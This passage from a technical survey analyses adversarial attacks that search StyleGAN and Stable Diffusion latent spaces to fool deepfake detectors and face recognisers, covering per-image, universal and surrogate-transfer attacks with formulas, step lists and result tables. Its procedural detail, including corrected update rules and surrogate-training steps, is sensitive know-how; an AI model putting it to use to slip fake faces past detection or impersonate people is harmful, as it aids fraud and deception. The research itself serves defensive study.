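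A single search can fool both forensic classifiers if it uses the gradients of both. Li and colleagues tried adding the two losses, averaging the logits, and alternating between the classifiers from step to step. All three methods reduced EfficientNet's accuracy to 0.5% or less and Xception's to 0%.

They also changed the noise one generator level at a time, taking three steps of 0.05 with $z$ fixed. The levels run from 1 (coarsest) to 8 (finest).

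| Accuracy by noise level changed | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6, 7 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 75% | 35% | 1% |
| Xception | 93% | 87% | 88% | 85% | 57% | 23% | 0% |

Changing levels 1 to 3 has no effect on EfficientNet and little on Xception, while changing any one of levels 6 to 8 is enough to defeat both. Forensic classifiers may rely mainly on fine texture, but the finer levels also have far more noise values to change, which could explain the result too. If the eight levels correspond to the eight doublings from 4 to 1024 pixels, level 1 has 64 noise values and level 6 has 65,536. As in the toy example, a sign step that changes about a thousand times as many values can move the logit much further, even if each value matters less. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the experiment with larger steps at the coarse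 levels, so that the total movement is the same at each level.

Larger steps would damage the face, however. Li and colleagues found that changes to the coarse noise can alter a person's apparent gender, beard or haircut. An optimiser can cause such changes because it pushes all the noise values in whatever direction helps the attack. Random values mostly cancel out, which is why the identity stayed the same when Karras and colleagues redrew the noise at random.

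A search is usually weaker when it can change only a few numbers. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues found this in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, using generators that have one adjustable number per facial attribute. They used the gradient of a gender classifier to adjust these numbers. The classifier's accuracy was 52% when they changed only the eyeglasses, 35% when they changed only the age, and 14% when they changed only the nose shape. It was between 1% and 3% when they changed three attributes together in a single generator.

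For comparison, they drew ten random settings for each face and kept the one on which the classifier did worst. With the same generators, accuracy stayed at 81% or higher. With another generator, AttGAN, the random draws reduced accuracy to 32.8% when five attributes could change, while the gradient search reduced it only to 70.4%. With six attributes, the two methods were almost equal, at 40.4% and 39.4%. When a search has so few numbers to change, random sampling takes little compute and can show whether the gradient is helping at all.

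### Choosing the face and keeping it realistic

The attack by Li and colleagues produces whatever face the random code happens to give. Shamshad and colleagues wanted to choose features such as the pose or hair colour as well, so they searched W+ in StyleGAN2 with an objective of three terms. When a reference photograph $x_r$ supplies the features, they minimise

$$\|\phi(G(w,\eta)) - \phi(x_r)\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\|w - w_s\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\,\mathrm{BCE}(C(G(w,\eta)),\ \text{real})$$

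Here $w$ is the code in W+, $w_s$ its starting value, $\eta$ the noise inputs and $C$ the forensic classifier. The function $\phi$ returns the features from one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for two classes, which is low when the forensic classifier classifies the image as real.

The first term makes the generated face resemble the reference. To transfer only part of its appearance, Shamshad and colleagues changed the codes of only some layers: the first four for pose, the next four for expression and the last ten for colour. The search usually fooled the classifier after 20 to 30 steps. An alternative is to find the reference's W+ code by inversion, copy the relevant layers and then run the attack, but this took 105 seconds per image, compared with 23 for the joint search. Both methods succeeded on all 100 samples.

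A written description can replace the photograph. The first term is then the distance between the generated image and the text, measured by CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to place matching images and text close together. The search needs a good starting point, so Shamshad and colleagues drew 50 random codes and began from the one whose face best matched the text.

Leaving out any of the three terms causes a different failure. Without the first, the face may pass as real but have none of the requested features. Without the third, the method is an ordinary face editor, and the classifier will probably still detect the result. Without the second, the search can move anywhere in W+, including to codes for distorted faces. (Tang and colleagues used the opposite penalty in their attack on FaceNet.)

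Shamshad and colleagues say they used a high $\lambda_1$ for the pose layers because pose requires a large change. In the formula as printed, a high $\lambda_1$ increases the penalty on a large change, so anyone repeating the attack should tune the value and not rely on this explanation.

The next table gives the success rates against the five forensic classifiers for which they report white-box results. They trained four of these on StyleGAN2 faces. The fifth, published by Wang and colleagues, was trained on 720,000 images, half real and half from an older GAN. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of network features in two sets of images, and a lower value means the generated set is closer to real photographs.

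| Attack | Four StyleGAN2 classifiers | Wang's classifier | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on pixels | 95% to 100% | 86% | 49.54 |
| FGSM on pixels | 100% | 95% | 38.24 |
| Style codes only, photograph as guide | 100% | 89% | 28.31 |
| Style codes and noise, photograph as guide | 100% | 100% | 26.44 |
| Style codes only, text as guide | 100% | 91% | 34.73 |
| Style codes and noise, text as guide | 100% | 100% | 31.92 |

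Success rates hardly distinguish the attacks. FGSM even did better against Wang's classifier than either latent attack did without noise. That classifier had an accuracy of only 81% before any attack, so some of the faces may have passed as real already. The latent attacks have better FIDs, even though the pixel attacks could change each value by no more than 0.06. Still, the table lacks an FID for unattacked StyleGAN2 faces, so it doesn't show how much the latent attack itself reduces realism. FID also describes a whole set of images, so it can be good even if a few faces are badly distorted.

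None of these terms preserves the person's identity, but Shamshad and colleagues show that adding an identity loss can. In their examples, a face given white hair or red lipstick fools the classifier and is still recognisable as the same person. An attacker who must keep a face already used on other accounts needs this fourth term.

An attack can also stay close to its starting point without a penalty, by limiting the number or size of its steps. Poursaeed and colleagues stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake, and they discarded images that needed too many updates before using the rest for adversarial training. Li and colleagues took only a few small steps. With noise steps of 0.1, the faces still resembled the originals after three steps but were visibly distorted after nine. Early stopping is simpler than a penalty because it has no weight to tune, but it leaves the image just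 past the decision boundary, where recompressing the file may be enough to push it back.

The attacker must also choose how to measure distance in the latent space. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) justifies the $L_2$ norm by relating it to a natural model of noise in that space. It also reports that gradient descent found changes that looked smaller than those from an earlier search in a GAN's latent space. The argument for $L_2$ suits StyleGAN's $z$, whose numbers all come from the same normal distribution. It is weaker for W+, because the mapping network can stretch some directions and compress others. Of two codes at the same distance from $w_s$, one may produce a normal face and the other a distorted one.

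### The same search in diffusion models

The search only needs a generator that can pass gradients back to its input, so it also works with diffusion models. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) attacked two forensic classifiers with Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into an image matching a written prompt. They kept the prompt fixed and changed only the starting noise, taking up to 100 gradient steps. Each step takes more computation than in StyleGAN because Stable Diffusion removes noise over many rounds, and the gradient has to be computed back through all of them.

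For each of 1,000 prompts, Zhou and colleagues collected six images that a classifier labelled "fake" at the start of the search and "real" at the end. Many of the searches took only about ten steps. Because the researchers kept drawing new starting noise until they had six images, the experiment shows that such images exist for every prompt but doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds.

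They conclude that the classifiers had learned patterns tied to the starting noise and missed the more general traces that the generator leaves. The attack alone is weak evidence for this. The starting noise affects nearly everything in the picture, so a classifier that responds slightly to many features could fail in the same way without having learned anything specific about the noise. Their finding that retraining on these images improved detection of other generators' images is better evidence.

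*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses another part of Stable Diffusion, the autoencoder, which compresses an image into a smaller array and reconstructs it. The attack changes this array using gradients from a surrogate classifier, then decodes it into an image. It can therefore start from any photograph without the slow inversion that StyleGAN requires.

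## One latent setting that fools the classifier on many images

The searches described so far start again for every face. Carlini and Farid instead looked for one setting of StyleGAN's inputs that would make almost any face generated with it pass as real. Attacks of this kind already existed for pixels. A survey, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), defines a universal perturbation as a single change $\delta$ such that

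$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for almost all } x$$

where $x$ is any image of the kind the classifier normally receives. The attacker computes $\delta$ once and adds it to every image. In the latent version, all the faces share one part of the generator's input, while the rest stays random.

### The target

Carlini and Farid attacked the forensic classifier that Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues presented in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019). Shamshad and colleagues later attacked the same classifier image by image.

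The classifier is a ResNet-50, a standard image network. Wang's team started with a version already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 720,000 images. Half were real, and the other half came from 20 models of ProGAN, the generator from which Karras and colleagues developed StyleGAN. The team also blurred and JPEG-compressed training images so that the classifier would still work on images altered in these ways.

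Wang's team tested whether a classifier trained on one generator could recognise fakes from others, and it largely could. On the 94,036 test images the team released, Carlini and Farid measured an AUC of 0.97, which stayed above 0.94 under compression and blurring. For StyleGAN images alone, the classifier's AUC was 0.99, although its training data included none.

### Optimising one vector for every face

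Carlini and Farid describe StyleGAN as a function $g(z, w)$, in which $z$ sets high-level attributes such as pose and hair length, and $w$ sets low-level ones such as freckles. They look for a single $\tilde w$ that works with any $z$:

1. Draw a random starting value $\tilde w_0$.
2. Draw a random $z$ and generate the image $g(z, \tilde w)$.
3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's score $f$ with respect to $\tilde w$. A higher score means "more likely fake".
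4. Change $\tilde w$ so that the score falls.
5. Go back to step 2 and draw a new $z$.

Over many rounds this approximately minimises the average score over all faces:

$$\min_{\tilde w} \; \mathbb{E}_z\left[f(g(z, \tilde w))\right]$$

Because every round uses a new face, only changes that help on most faces accumulate. As an invented example, suppose $\tilde w$ has two values and three faces have logits of 1.5, 1.8 and 1.2, where a positive logit means "fake". Raising the first value by 1 raises the logits by 2, 2 and 1. Raising the second by 1 changes them by +1, −1 and 0, which cancels out. The shared search therefore lowers the first value and leaves the second roughly where it was. Lowering the first by 1.3 brings the logits to −1.1, −0.8 and −0.1, so all three faces pass as real.

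An attack on the first face alone could bring that face's logit to zero by changing both values by 0.5 each. If it changed only the first value, it would need a change of 0.75. A universal change therefore usually has to be larger than one made for a single face, unless the classifier has a weakness that the same change can exploit for nearly all faces.

Anyone who wants to repeat the attack should know that the update formula in the paper has a sign problem. At each step it adds the gradient of $f$ to $\tilde w$. This raises $f$, which would make the faces *easier* to detect. The accompanying text says that the step maximises the classifier's loss, and the plus sign would be right if $f$ were that loss. But the paper defines $f$ as the fakeness score, and its formula for a universal pixel attack minimises $f$, so the plus is probably a slip. The formula also has no step size. A version that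 does what the text describes is

$$\tilde w \leftarrow \tilde w - \alpha\, \nabla_{\tilde w} f(g(z, \tilde w))$$

with a small positive $\alpha$.

### Style vector or noise inputs?

Interpreting $\tilde w$ as the style vector, as the letter $w$ suggests, doesn't fit how StyleGAN works, because $z$ affects the image only through the style vector that the mapping network computes from it. If the attacker fixed that vector at every layer, drawing a new $z$ would change nothing, and every image would show the same person with slightly different hair. Carlini and Farid show several pairs of images, each with one image made using ordinary settings and one using $\tilde w$, and describe the two as nearly indistinguishable.

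The noise inputs fit much better. Karras and colleagues give freckles as an example of what these inputs control, and changing the inputs doesn't change the face's identity. The abstract of Carlini and Farid's paper also mentions adding "a single noise pattern" in the latent space. On this reading, the attacker optimises one set of noise inputs and reuses it for every face. This is an inference, because the paper never uses StyleGAN's own term for these inputs and no code is available to check.

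Another possibility is that $\tilde w$ is a style vector used only in the fine layers, while the coarse layers still take theirs from $z$. The images would then show different people but would tend to share the same colour scheme, which is hard to reconcile with nearly indistinguishable pairs.

The choice matters for judging the attack because a search over the noise inputs can adjust far more values. A 1024-pixel StyleGAN has two noise grids at each resolution, about 2.8 million values in total, compared with 512 in a style vector. Li and colleagues showed that changing the noise inputs alone can defeat two forensic classifiers completely, but they computed new noise for each face, which is easier than finding one pattern that works on many faces.

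Optimised noise may also damage the picture. *One Model to Reconstruct Them All* (2020) found that StyleGAN's noise inputs can carry more than random detail. The printed update doesn't keep $\tilde w$ close to the values that StyleGAN normally receives, so a tester would have to add a limit or inspect the faces.

### What an AUC of 0.17 means

The universal $\tilde w$ lowered the classifier's AUC on StyleGAN images from 0.99 to 0.17. In 83% of random pairs of one real photograph and one attacked image, the classifier rates the real photograph as more likely to be fake.

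Carlini and Farid don't give a success rate for this attack, but the AUC of 0.17 implies a minimum. If the threshold is set so that the classifier flags 5% of real photographs and catches a share $t$ of the attacked images, each caught image scores higher than at least 95% of the photographs. The AUC must then be at least $0.95t$, so $t$ can be at most $0.17/0.95$, or about 18%, and at least 82% of the attacked images pass.

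A similar calculation works for the images before the attack. Each image that the classifier misses scores lower than the 5% of photographs it flags, so if it misses a share $m$, at least $0.05m$ of all pairs are in the wrong order. Only 1% of pairs were, so $m$ is at most 20%, and the classifier caught at least 80% of the images. An attacker who just redraws faces would then need at least five uploads on average to get one past the classifier, compared with at most 1.2 with the universal setting.

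The defender could reverse the scores, which would turn 0.17 into 0.83. But reversing them would also turn the 0.99 on ordinary StyleGAN images into 0.01, so it only makes sense if nearly all the fakes come from this attack.

### Comparison with the attacks on pixels

Carlini and Farid also attacked this classifier by changing pixels. The table lists the white-box attacks for which they report the AUC before and after.

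| Attack | Computed | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the lowest-order bit of 40% of pixels | For each image | 0.966 | 0.27 |
| Cover 1% of the image with a noise patch | Once | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| Shared latent setting | Once | 0.99 | 0.17 |

An attack that could flip the lowest-order bit of any number of pixels reduced the AUC to 0.0005. The latent attack is therefore not the strongest, and it is an exception to the introduction's claim that the white-box attacks bring the AUC below 0.1.

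The patch is the closest comparison to the latent attack because both are universal. Carlini and Farid optimised a square of 24 by 24 pixels on 5,000 fake images and tested it on 10,000 others. It lowers the AUC further than the latent attack and works on images from any of the generators in the test set, whereas the latent attack requires StyleGAN. But the patch puts a square of noise in the corner of a portrait, which a moderator would notice and cropping would remove. The latent attack leaves no such obvious mark. Carlini and Farid consider its images as photorealistic as the originals, but they didn't test this with human judges or report a measure of image quality.

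Another of their pixel attacks looks for the smallest change that gets an image past the threshold. Flipping the lowest-order bit of 4% of pixels got 89.7% of the fakes past it, and flipping just under 11% got nearly all of them past. But images that barely pass at a 5% false-alarm rate still score higher than almost 95% of photographs, so the AUC would stay high even with a success rate near 100%.

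### Why one setting may be enough

The classifier was unusually fragile. Carlini and Farid cut its detection rate to 50% with an $L_2$ change of 0.02 over the whole image. Reducing an ImageNet classifier with the same architecture to chance takes a change more than 16 times as large.

They also averaged the pixel changes that fooled the classifier on 2,000 StyleGAN images. The average showed a regular grid aligned with the 8-by-8-pixel blocks that JPEG compression uses. Unrelated changes would have produced a nearly featureless average, so these changes had a lot in common, which a universal attack requires.

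Carlini and Farid suspected the grid comes from JPEG artifacts in the training images but hadn't confirmed it. If they are right, the latent setting may work because of a flaw in one training set. A classifier trained on differently compressed images might be much harder to fool with a single setting, even if it remained easy to fool one image at a time.

### What the attacker saves

*Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) states that universal perturbations are significantly more computationally efficient because the attacker generates only one, but notes that the first algorithm for finding them in pixels was itself quite computationally intensive. The same trade-off applies in latent space. After the optimisation, each new face takes one pass through the generator, which the attacker has to run anyway.

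How much computation a universal setting saves depends on the attack it replaces. The search by Shamshad and colleagues took 23 seconds per image, so 1,000 faces would take over six hours. Li and colleagues needed only one or two steps for most faces. Carlini and Farid don't report how many steps their universal search took, but if it were 10,000, it would use fewer steps in total than such a short search only after 5,000 to 10,000 faces. Carlini and Farid's image-by-image pixel attacks took less than 0.1 seconds per image, which they describe as not especially demanding.

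Needing less access to the classifier may matter more. An image-by-image search needs the classifier's weights for every face, while the universal search needs them only once. Someone who had the weights for a week could keep generating faces that fool the classifier after losing access, or give the setting to people who never had the weights. The attack would work until the operator retrained the classifier, and the operator would have a good starting point because all the fakes would share the same setting. If the setting is a noise pattern, averaging enough of the faces might reveal it.

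### What the black-box result covers

The paper's black-box attack changed pixels, so it doesn't show that a universal latent attack works without access to the classifier. Carlini and Farid trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, as a surrogate and flipped the lowest-order bits of fake images until the surrogate failed. The surrogate's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.003. They then gave the same images to Wang's classifier, whose AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.22.

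The surrogate was clearly a weaker detector than the target, so the attacker didn't need to match the target's quality. But both were trained on ProGAN images. (The paper gives the size of the surrogate's training set as one million images in one place and two million in another.) Carlini and Farid didn't try the latent setting on the surrogate, so the 0.22 doesn't show whether that setting would transfer.

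They also didn't report the latent attack against any other classifier, though they had one by Frank and colleagues available. Flipping the lowest-order bit of half the pixels reduced that classifier's detection rate on ProGAN images from 99% to 0%. They didn't report whether the latent images still fool the classifier after recompression, or which StyleGAN model produced them. The choice of model also matters for the 0.99, because the StyleGAN images in Wang's test set show scenes and objects, not faces.

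*An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* (Abdullah, Cheruvu et al., 2024) calls the latent attack a preliminary evaluation and notes that it assumes white-box access. "Preliminary" is fair, since the experiment used one generator and one target. A stronger test would optimise the setting on one set of latent codes, measure its success rate on new ones at a fixed false-alarm rate, and compare that with the success rate of a random setting shared by all the faces. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that part of the effect comes from giving every face the same setting, whatever its value.

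### Other universal changes in latent space

No one seems to have published a later test of a universal perturbation in StyleGAN. The most similar studies use variational autoencoders instead.

In the earlier *LatentPoison*, Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) learned a single vector that turns non-smiling faces into smiling ones when added to their latent codes, and does the reverse when subtracted. In one version, a separate classifier recognised the new expression with an average confidence of 0.98 for added smiles and 0.95 for removed ones. The vector didn't fool the classifier, because the expression in the picture had actually changed. The experiment shows that one direction in a latent space can have the same effect on nearly every image, which Creswell and colleagues attribute to the space's almost linear structure.

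Shuo Wang (who did not work on the forensic classifier), Chen and colleagues came closer to a universal attack in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (2020). They changed one feature of an image's code, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit, and looked for a change that would also fool the classifier on other images of the same class. They report that such changes exist for digits and faces, but their default criterion requires a change to work on only 20% of a class, far below the 82% minimum implied by Carlini and Farid's AUC. Making a 7 look more like a 1 can also change the correct label.

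More recent work on diffusion models again uses a separate search for each image. Zhou and colleagues describe a "universal vulnerability" in the two forensic classifiers they attacked, meaning that their attack worked for every prompt. They didn't test whether one array of starting noise would work for many images.

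## Transferring latent attacks from a surrogate classifier

An attacker who can't compute the target's gradients can still compute those of another classifier that does the same job. The attacker searches StyleGAN's latent space until a face fools this surrogate, then submits the face to the target. The search doesn't use the target's outputs, so it works even on a platform that accepts only one upload and returns no result. However, the success rate is lower. Against forensic classifiers, latent attacks that almost always fool the surrogate have fooled an unseen target between 10% and 64% of the time.

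### The procedure

1. Obtain one or more surrogates. For a forensic target, the attacker can generate faces with StyleGAN, collect photographs and train a standard image network to tell them apart. For face recognition, several good networks are public.
2. Check the surrogate on images that it didn't see in training. The gradients of a poor classifier are of little use.
3. Run the gradient search with the surrogate's loss in place of the target's.
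4. Keep going for a few steps after the surrogate first gives the wanted answer. The target's decision boundary lies somewhere else, so an image that only just fools the surrogate will often fail.
5. Submit the result to the target.

Training a surrogate takes little compute. The two forensic classifiers that Li and colleagues used were each trained for only three passes over 100,000 images. An attack on face recognition takes more compute per image when it has to start from a particular person's photograph, because the photograph must first be inverted into a latent code. In *Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection* (2024), finding the latent code takes 1,200 steps, while the attack itself takes only 50. The finished images are then tested on four published recognisers and three commercial services.

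### What one surrogate achieves

Li and colleagues made 5,000 faces with EfficientNet's gradients, stopping each search after three steps, and then tested Xception on them. Xception's accuracy on generated faces fell from 93% to 50%. The attack nearly failed in the other direction, as faces made with Xception's gradients lowered EfficientNet's accuracy only from 97% to 90%.

Even the weak result would help an attacker who can upload repeatedly. EfficientNet lets through 3% of ordinary StyleGAN faces and 10% of attacked ones. If uploads are independent, the average number needed to get one face through falls from 33 to 10. Against Xception, it falls from 14 to 2.

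It isn't clear why the two directions differ so much. Xception may be the easier target. It was less accurate before the attack, and its accuracy fell further when Li and colleagues changed the coarse and middle noise levels.

Both classifiers had learned from the same images and started from weights trained on ImageNet, which favors the attacker. A social network's private detector may share neither its training images nor its initial weights with any surrogate the attacker can build.

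### Using several surrogates

A face that fools five classifiers at once should be more likely to fool a sixth. The simplest ensemble attack adds up the surrogates' losses and searches for a latent code that makes the sum small:

$$\min_w \; \sum_{k} L_k(w)$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss of surrogate $k$ for the label "real". Li and colleagues tested their ensemble attack only on the two classifiers whose gradients they had used, so their results don't show whether a face that fools both would also fool a third.

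Shamshad and colleagues did run this test, with their text-guided search in StyleGAN2. They left out one forensic classifier at a time, ran the search on all the others and submitted the faces to the one they had left out. They also tried meta-learning, which rehearses the transfer during the search. Suppose there are six classifiers:

1. Set one aside as the unseen target. The search never uses it.
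2. Pick one of the other five at random as a practice target. The remaining four are the practice surrogates.
3. Take a trial step that lowers the loss of the four practice surrogates.
4. Compute the practice target's loss at the new position.
5. Go back to the original position and take a real step that lowers both losses together.
6. Pick a new practice target and repeat.

In the usual form of this technique, with $L_S$ for the summed loss of the practice surrogates, $L_p$ for the practice target's loss and $\alpha$ for the size of the trial step, each round lowers

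$$L_S(w) + L_p\big(w - \alpha \nabla L_S(w)\big)$$

For a small trial step this is approximately

$$L_S(w) + L_p(w) - \alpha\, \nabla L_S(w) \cdot \nabla L_p(w)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary ensemble loss. The added third term is lowest where the gradients of the practice surrogates and the practice target point the same way. The search therefore favours latent codes at which a step that fools four classifiers also helps against the fifth. Whether the step also helps against the sixth classifier depends on how much it resembles the other five.

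| Unseen target | Error without an attack | Success with ensemble | Success with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6% | 11% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 32% | 37% |
| DenseNet-121 | 4% | 54% | 64% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | under 10% | 46% | 55% |
| Xception | under 10% | 11% | 14% |
| Mean | | 30.8% | 36.4% |

The same search had succeeded every time on most targets when it used the classifiers' own gradients. Meta-learning did better than the ensemble on all five targets, but the gains are small. Shamshad and colleagues don't say how many faces these percentages are based on. If they used 100, as in their image-guided tests, the difference between 54% and 64% could be due to chance. A real improvement is more likely given that meta-learning did better on every target.

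The lowest success rates may reflect the classifiers' ordinary errors rather than transfer. On a test set that was half real photographs, ResNet-18 misclassified 6% of the images without an attack. If all of these errors were on generated faces, it missed 12% of those faces, which equals the attack's success rate with meta-learning. Xception's error rate was below 10%, so it could have missed almost 20% of the generated faces, more than the 14% in the table. The paper doesn't mention excluding faces that the classifiers misclassified without an attack. The success rates for the other three classifiers are too high for such errors to explain.

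Face recognition has the same problem. *Adv-TGD* (2026) searches a diffusion model's latent space using the gradients of three surrogate recognisers. In its tests, unaltered images already count as successful impersonations between 0.8% and 13.6% of the time, depending on the target and the photo collection.

The two papers also rank the same architectures in opposite order. Li and colleagues found Xception easy to fool and EfficientNet hard, while in the table above EfficientNet is far easier to fool than Xception. The papers used different versions of StyleGAN and different searches, and the classifiers came from separate training runs, so any of these differences may explain the reversal. Architecture alone doesn't predict how well a latent attack will transfer to a classifier.

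### How similar the surrogate has to be

The largest test of what surrogate and target need to share uses pixel noise. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of manipulated and generated faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training fakes. They then used each detector in turn to attack 2,000 fake images and tested the altered images on all the others. They allowed changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels and counted only images that the target had classified correctly before the attack.

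Attacks transferred poorly between two randomly chosen detectors. The average success rate was 7.2% with AutoAttack, a standard collection of pixel attacks, and 19.5% with CW-EOT, which optimises over randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of the image to push it past the decision boundary by a margin. With AutoAttack, sharing an architecture raised success the most, by 22 percentage points. With CW-EOT, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data added 19.

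If latent attacks behave similarly, the published StyleGAN results overstate how well the attacks transfer, because the surrogates in both papers shared the target's training data and pretraining. Nobody seems to have repeated the leave-one-out test with a forensic classifier trained on different photographs or on another generator's fakes.

Mamede and colleagues also report a much higher figure, 64.5%, which counts an image as a success if *any* eligible surrogate, with either attack, produced a version that fools the target. Surrogates with the target's architecture or its complete set of training fakes are not eligible. The experiment's design leaves 30 or 40 surrogates per target, and so 60 or 80 versions of every image. An attacker with one upload wouldn't know which version to send. With 60 uploads and a free choice of face, an attacker could just generate new faces and have a 95% chance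 of getting at least one past a detector that catches 95% of fakes. The figure is more useful to a defender, because it shows that a target can resist most surrogates and still have a weakness that one of them reveals.

### Do latent changes transfer better than pixel noise?

Published results conflict on how well latent attacks transfer. Li and colleagues concluded that pixel noise transfers better than their latent changes, with one exception. The table shows the target classifier's accuracy, so a lower number means better transfer.

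| Attack on the surrogate | EfficientNet to Xception | Xception to EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 97% |
| Latent search | 50% | 90% |
| PGD, up to 0.3 per pixel value | 0% | 86% |
| FGSM, up to 0.3 per pixel value | 0% | 13% |
| PGD, $L_2$ limit of 0.3 for the whole image | 81% | 95% |

The noise that beat the latent search is the plainly visible kind, with changes of up to about 76 of 255 brightness levels. The tiny noise of the $L_2$ attack transferred *worse* than the latent search. The experiment thus compares latent changes with noise that is far more visible and with noise that is far less so. Somewhere between the two is a noise level that people notice exactly as often as the latent changes, and a fair test would use that level. (The FGSM figures also deserve some caution. Li and colleagues give EfficientNet's accuracy under a direct FGSM attack as 13% in one table and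 0% in another.)

Xiao, Gao and colleagues found the opposite for face recognition in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021). They changed only an area shaped like an eyeglass frame. The pixel version of the attack adjusts the pixels in this area directly. In the latent version, StyleGAN2 generates a face, the program copies the part under the frame into the attacker's photograph, and the search adjusts the generator's W+ code and noise inputs. The result looks like somebody else's eyes and brows blended into the attacker's face.

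Xiao and colleagues attacked the recogniser ArcFace on 400 pairs of photographs for each goal and tested the resulting images on two other recognisers and two commercial services. The success rates below are for CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity portraits.

| Goal and method | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, pixel search | 30% | 71% | 16% | 74% |
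| Dodging, latent search | 61% | 94% | 80% | 99% |
| Impersonation, pixel search | 50% | 34% | 25% | 8% |
| Impersonation, latent search | 58% | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Impersonation, pasting in the other person's eye area | 37% | 30% | 24% | 9% |

The last row, a baseline without any search, shows that much of the success at impersonation comes from looking like the other person around the eyes, although the latent search adds to it. With FaceNet as the surrogate, however, the latent search fooled ArcFace only 28% of the time and CosFace 25%, compared with 30% and 33% for the pixel search and 47% and 37% for plain pasting.

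The pixel attack's noise was limited to 40 brightness levels, but this didn't put it at an unfair disadvantage, even though the latent search had no such limit. Xiao and colleagues had tried other limits and found that transfer improved as the noise grew to about 40 levels, then worsened. They attribute the decline to overfitting, in which a search with a looser limit finds changes that work only on the surrogate. More noise therefore doesn't always improve transfer, although the forensic experiment might suggest that it does.

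A later study of face recognition is consistent with Xiao's. In *ImU* (2023), An, Yao and colleagues searched W+ for changes to the whole face that a person could imitate with make-up. They describe their black-box attack's transfer to a second recogniser as low, but much higher than that of adversarial noise printed on eyeglass frames. They also tested an attribute-editing attack, SemAdv, whose changes amount to unlimited noise over the whole picture. Its images transferred reasonably well at first, but cropping, rescaling and adding random noise cut its success rate by more than half on half of the recognisers. The make-up attack then had a higher success rate on all of them. The large noise in the forensic experiment might similarly lose some of its lead if a platform recompressed every upload, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

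### Why both results can be true

The two findings are about different classifiers, and the three-pixel generator from the earlier example shows why this could matter. It produces images $x = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2).

The surrogate's logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, with weights $s$, and the target's logit has weights $t$. If the attacker takes a step of length $\epsilon$ straight against the surrogate's gradient, the target's logit changes by

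$$-\epsilon\,\|t\|\cos(s, t) \quad\text{in pixel space}$$

$$-\epsilon\,\|A^{\top}t\|\cos(A^{\top}s,\, A^{\top}t) \quad\text{in latent space}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A pixel attack transfers if the two classifiers' weights point in similar directions, while a latent attack transfers if they do so after multiplication by $A^{\top}$, which keeps only the part that the generator can act on.

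Take a surrogate with weights (2, 1, −1) and a target with weights (4, −1, 0), both with a constant of −1. In pixel space their cosine is 0.69. Multiplying by $A^{\top}$ gives (3, −1) for both, so in latent space the cosine is 1. The attacks from the earlier example then have the following effect, where a positive logit means "fake":

| | Image | Surrogate's logit | Target's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
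| Start | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| After the pixel attack | (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| After the latent attack | (0.2, 1, 1.6) | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The pixel attack fools the surrogate but not the target, although a slightly larger change would fool both. The latent attack fools both, and it would do so whatever path it took, because the two classifiers give the same score to every image this generator can make. Their weights differ by (2, −2, 1), and $2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$ is zero for all of the generator's images. (This is the rule from before, that the second pixel equals the first plus half the third.)

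In this example, a surrogate has weights (7, −5, 3) and a target has weights (5, −7, 3), both with a constant of 3. They are nearly the same classifier in pixel space, where their weights have a cosine of 0.95. The starting image has logits of 5 and 1, and a pixel attack that moves each value by 0.4 lowers both by 6, to −1 and −5. But in latent space the weights become (2, 1) and (−2, −1), with a cosine of −1. Every latent step that lowers one logit raises the other by the same amount. The two logits add up to 6 for any image from this generator, so they can't both be negative. No latent code therefore fools both classifiers, and an ensemble attack would also fail.

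For real networks, the same formulas hold approximately over a small step, with gradients replacing the weights and the generator's derivative $\partial G/\partial z$ replacing $A$. Li's ensemble attack succeeded, so the two detectors in that work cannot be as extreme a case as the second pair.

An experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports this account. They repeated the impersonation attack using a StyleGAN2 trained on cars instead of faces. It still fooled ArcFace, the surrogate, 98.5% of the time, but it fooled CosFace only 9.5% of the time and FaceNet 10.8%. With the face generator, the figures were 100%, 58% and 46%. Presumably the face generator's attacks transferred better because they changed the shape of eyes and brows, which every recogniser has to respond to. These attacks alter only a small pasted area, so the result may not carry over fully to attacks that change the whole image.

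When the target's weights are secret, an attacker can't compare its gradient with a surrogate's, but can compute the cosine between the gradients of several surrogates with respect to the latent code. This can be done before making any adversarial images. If the cosine is low, attacks are unlikely to transfer to an unseen target.

### A recent test on object classifiers

*Latent Transfer Attack*, from March 2026, is the most thorough recent test of whether attacks found by searching a latent space transfer to other classifiers, although it doesn't use StyleGAN. It uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which compresses each 256-by-256-pixel photograph to a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers at each position.

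1. Encode the photograph as such a grid.
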